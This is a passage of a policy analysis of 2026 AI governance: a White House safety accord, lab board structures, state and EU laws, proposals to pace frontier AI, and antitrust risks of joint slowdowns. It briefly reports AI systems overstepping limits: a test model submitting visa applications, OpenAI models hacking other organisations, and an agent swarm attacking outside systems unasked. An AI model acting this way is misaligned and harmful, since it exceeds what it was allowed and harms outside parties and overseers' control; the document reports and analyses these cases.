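4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. A developer could satisfy all four layers while training its next model as fast as its chips allow. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and wanted the companies to police themselves. Signing also required little change, since the companies had already adopted several of the practices, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

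The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed to some in December. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each company promised to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By the end of January, each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have convened its board committee. But nobody has set the auditors a deadline for finishing, and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes that the consequences of non-compliance are unclear. The companies also hire their own auditors, who may be lenient for the same reason as New York's emissions-testing garages.

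Still, the accord may improve governance more than imitation did. Seven of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on internal audit. Six large companies have now promised to hire outside auditors within about three months of signing.

The government can also punish companies informally. In October, officials from the task force behind the accord warned that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of these officials, Emil Michael, is building the incident-reporting system and is also the Pentagon official who insisted in March that the ban on Anthropic still stood. A company has good reason to fear such officials, but the officials can use the same power against a company whose values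 they dislike.

### Boards that can overrule a chief executive

The accord's last layer depends on directors, who can restrain a chief executive only if they have the power and are willing to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to give that power to people who don't profit from the company.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They choose some of its directors, and Anthropic designed the trust so that they would eventually choose a majority. The trustees can therefore influence who runs the company, but most releases don't need their approval.

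Shareholders may be able to weaken the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule survived the share sale and the founders' 50.1% of the votes counts towards that majority, outside investors could not weaken the trust without the founders. But the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check, would need only some of the other shareholders to agree.

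Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit, but few people can enforce it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing in this duty, so people who own no shares cannot sue on this ground even if a release harms them. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough to sue, and many Anthropic employees may therefore qualify. But courts accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

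OpenAI's structure gives outsiders more control over individual releases, at least on paper. Since the restructuring of October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the company that runs the business, though it owned only about 26% of the shares at the time. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated these terms before allowing the restructuring. The main weakness is that most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

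OpenAI has also shown that a board may be unable to enforce a decision it has the legal power to make. In November 2023, the non-profit's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. Employees can press a company to keep its promises, but in this case they protected the chief executive from the board that was supposed to oversee him.

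A board also needs to know what is happening inside the company, because the power to halt a release is of little use to directors who don't hear safety warnings in time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 report in *The New York Times* that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings, and that the company's models started to hack other organisations some months later.

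### What the laws require

Laws in California, New York and the European Union apply to leading developers whatever their directors think. All three call for safety frameworks, but they differ in how much a breach could cost.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
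| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 makes some of a company's promises enforceable. A developer with revenue above $500 million must follow the framework it publishes, and it must not mislead the public about whether it does. The final version of New York's law closely follows SB 53.

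But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also decides which promises to put in the legally binding document. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 was already in force but gave California no obvious grounds to object. Making promises enforceable can even encourage companies to promise less.

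California's fines are also tiny compared with a leader's revenue. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. A fine of 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost the company far more than a fine.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and a company that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Companies that sign agree not to go ahead with a model unless its risks are acceptable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the EU's AI Office. The Commission has had the power to fine companies only since August 2026, so it is too early to know how strict it will be.

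The United States has no comparable federal law. In June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for AI developers. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order but wanted the government to have power to block dangerous releases (CGTN, 2026). In practice, the government could already stop some. That same month it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). A statute could define when the government may do this, which would protect both developers and the public.

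Congress could also weaken the existing rules. A House proposal would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Anthropic argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a federal law should override state laws only on the specific safety functions it covers. Democrats will control both houses from January (Parekh, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, 2026), but Trump can still veto what they pass.

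### Proposals to slow everyone down

None of these laws limits how fast companies develop AI. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argued that even an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

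Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's call on the day he published it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, had already publicly opposed slowing down.

In November, Amodei proposed principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table compares these principles with what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. It draws on Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

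| Principle | Proposed law | Anthropic's own practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Whenever training or internal use of a frontier model begins | Regular risk reports |
| Testing | By the government or licensed outsiders, who could block training and release | Outside reviews, but Anthropic makes the final decision |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Has begun working with them |
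| Wait before a new model helps to improve the next | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing | No training or release above set capability levels without matching gains in safety | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses control of its AI. The 14-day waits would then add 84 days in total, while the proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time Amodei wants. Both figures are generous, because they assume that AI makes no progress during the waits. Häggström thinks Anthropic should wait longer whatever its rivals do.

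Amodei argues that developers should move together because the gaps between them are small. He calls even a six-week delay "very substantial", Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. He estimates that American developers are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

That last gap is also the most serious problem with an American law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that reducing the risk to a very low level would take a slowdown of many years, much longer than the American lead. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and negotiate with China, and to resume slowly only if the talks fail. Amodei also wants to work with China on safety, but he rejects a pause because he fears authoritarian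 states would build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about how long safety work will take, a national law would help but could not provide enough time.

### Why a leader might ask for rules

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", an accusation that Anthropic was trying to turn regulation to its own advantage. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

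Anthropic's motives are hard to judge from the request alone, because a common rule would suit a company whether it feared for the world or for its market share. In Gan's main scenario, a firm level with its rivals loses about 8% of its stake if it alone waits three months, but less than 1% if they all wait. A leader might also hope that a general slowdown would keep its rivals behind it.

The details of a proposal reveal more. According to a post on X archived by The Code, Anthropic argues that SB 53 exempts smaller companies and that the kind of pacing Anthropic prefers would slow only the very best models, letting others catch up. Such a rule would shrink the leader's advantage, which counts against Sacks's accusation. A rule that made every developer wait equally long would protect the leader more.

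Anthropic also proposed in June a rating and assignment system to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, according to The Decoder. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have little reason to give up that choice. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that some of the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposals, published the same month, depended on steps that OpenAI had not spelled out. A company risks little by supporting requirements that nobody can apply yet.

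Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, accepts that Amodei may be sincere but doubts that this is enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would postpone its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks obey supervisors for fear of government penalties.

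Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the delay and the plan for a law in November. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or the law to help Anthropic, but one morning's trading is not enough to tell which. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, which is a real sacrifice. Its motives are most likely mixed. It is willing to make some sacrifices alone, but it wants a law before it makes the larger ones.

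### The legal risk of slowing down together

Even if companies all want to slow down, they take a legal risk by agreeing to do it. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to release fewer models, or release them later, resembles an agreement to restrict output, which courts usually rule illegal. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

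Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement that limits competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. There is good reason to be this strict, because a joint slowdown can hold back safety improvements as well as dangerous products. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

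Courts are more lenient towards cooperation that leaves companies free to compete. They usually assess it under the "rule of reason", which weighs its benefits against the harm to competition. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends copying a 2014 statement in which the government reassured companies that they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. By the same logic, AI developers could probably share a method for testing models, but agreeing on when to release them would be much riskier legally.

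Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would need government support, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

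The subscribers may find this hard to prove, because courts require evidence of an agreement, and executives can publicly support the same idea without agreeing to act on it. The companies also kept releasing stronger models that autumn, and Anthropic and OpenAI cut their prices. Even if the lawsuit fails, it could discourage executives from discussing a slowdown in detail.

The White House accord asks the companies to meet regularly to develop safety standards, but it does not remove the antitrust risk. The Supreme Court decided in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that government officials had known about it and approved. Companies are much safer when they jointly ask for a law, because American courts protect lobbying even if the resulting law would reduce competition. If Congress imposed a waiting period, each developer could obey it without making any agreement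 with its rivals.

Few antitrust experts want to exempt the industry. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of a group of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make companies more willing to share test results and warnings. But it would not stop subscribers from suing over an agreement to delay models, so developers that wanted such an agreement would still need protection from Congress.
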